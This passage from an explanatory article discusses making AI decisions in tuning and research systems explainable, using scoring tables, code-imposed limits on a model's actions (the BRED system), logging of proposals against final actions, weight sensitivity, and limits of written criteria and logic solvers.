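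| OSS-20b | 74% | 270 |
| GPT-4-mini | 67% | 214 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 57% | 134 |
| GPT-5 | 52% | 76 |
| Approve everything | 69% | 320 |
| Reject everything | 31% | 70 |

GPT-5 had the lowest cost of the seven models tested, but rejecting everything would have had a lower cost. The members' votes are an imperfect standard, and the study didn't test the same models without the table, so it gives no evidence that the table improves decisions. The table does let a reader see which criterion decided the result. Jansen and Pehlke call the boundary between the model and the formal process the "explainability barrier", and acknowledge that the model's own reasoning stays opaque.

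### When code overrides the model

In BRED, the research system from the section on memory, the model chooses the next action, but code can replace it. Wang, Gan and colleagues set four limits:

- Every round starts from the baseline until some solution has beaten it.
- The last 30% of rounds may only refine the best solution or stop.
- Before that phase, after three extensions in a row without progress, a further extension becomes a new line of work.
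- Also before that phase, the code refuses to stop if the best solution improved in either of the last two rounds.

When the code replaces an action, it also substitutes a fixed instruction and removes any special requirements the model had set. The model's reply has seven fields, including its assessment of the situation, the action and a rationale, but none can record what the code did afterwards. An auditor could therefore read a rationale for extending the best solution, see that the round started afresh, and conclude that the model had contradicted itself.

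Limiting the allowed actions can make a rationale less informative even without an override. In the last three of ten rounds of BRED's image-classification run, the code allowed only refining or stopping, and the system refined each time. No rationale from those rounds could explain why the system didn't start a new line.

The program should therefore log the model's proposal and the final action separately. In the running example, a developer might forbid more than two runs in a row with the same batch size. Trials 3 and 4 both used 32, which rules out A and B:

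```
Highest total:   option B (5.8)
Limit applied:   no more than two runs in a row with the same batch size
Action taken:    option C (5.6)
Decided by:      code limit
```

### Where a fixed rule does not fit

A computed decision is only as defensible as its rule, and people may disagree about the rule. If the weights for gain and information were both 0.4, the same scores would give C a total of 6.2 and B a total of 5.8. With the weight for run time kept at 0.2, B wins only if the weight for gain is above about 0.47. A developer who can't say why the weight for gain should be 0.5 rather than 0.4 can explain how the program reached B, but not why B was the better choice. The program can at least report the range of weights that leaves the winner unchanged.

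Some criteria are also hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of people's preferences based on written criteria with predictions from models trained on the full texts. The written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Emphasising the written criteria more also lost more of the preference they didn't capture. This is probably a smaller problem in tuning than in judging short stories, because tuning has a measurable goal.

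A rule can discard relevant information even when everyone accepts the rule. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with a logic solver on legal reasoning. The language models were more accurate, but they relied on assumptions that the text didn't state. The solver often couldn't derive a conclusion because the formal version of the text lacked those assumptions. Translation into logic could also add material, and in one example it introduced permissions and return obligations that weren't in the original premise.

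During tuning, an error message might show that trial 2 ran on damaged data. The scoring table has no column for this, so the model must either ignore it or adjust a score to reflect it, and readers won't see the reason for the adjustment. An "outside the criteria" field would let the model report the problem, and the program could pause for human review whenever the model fills it in.
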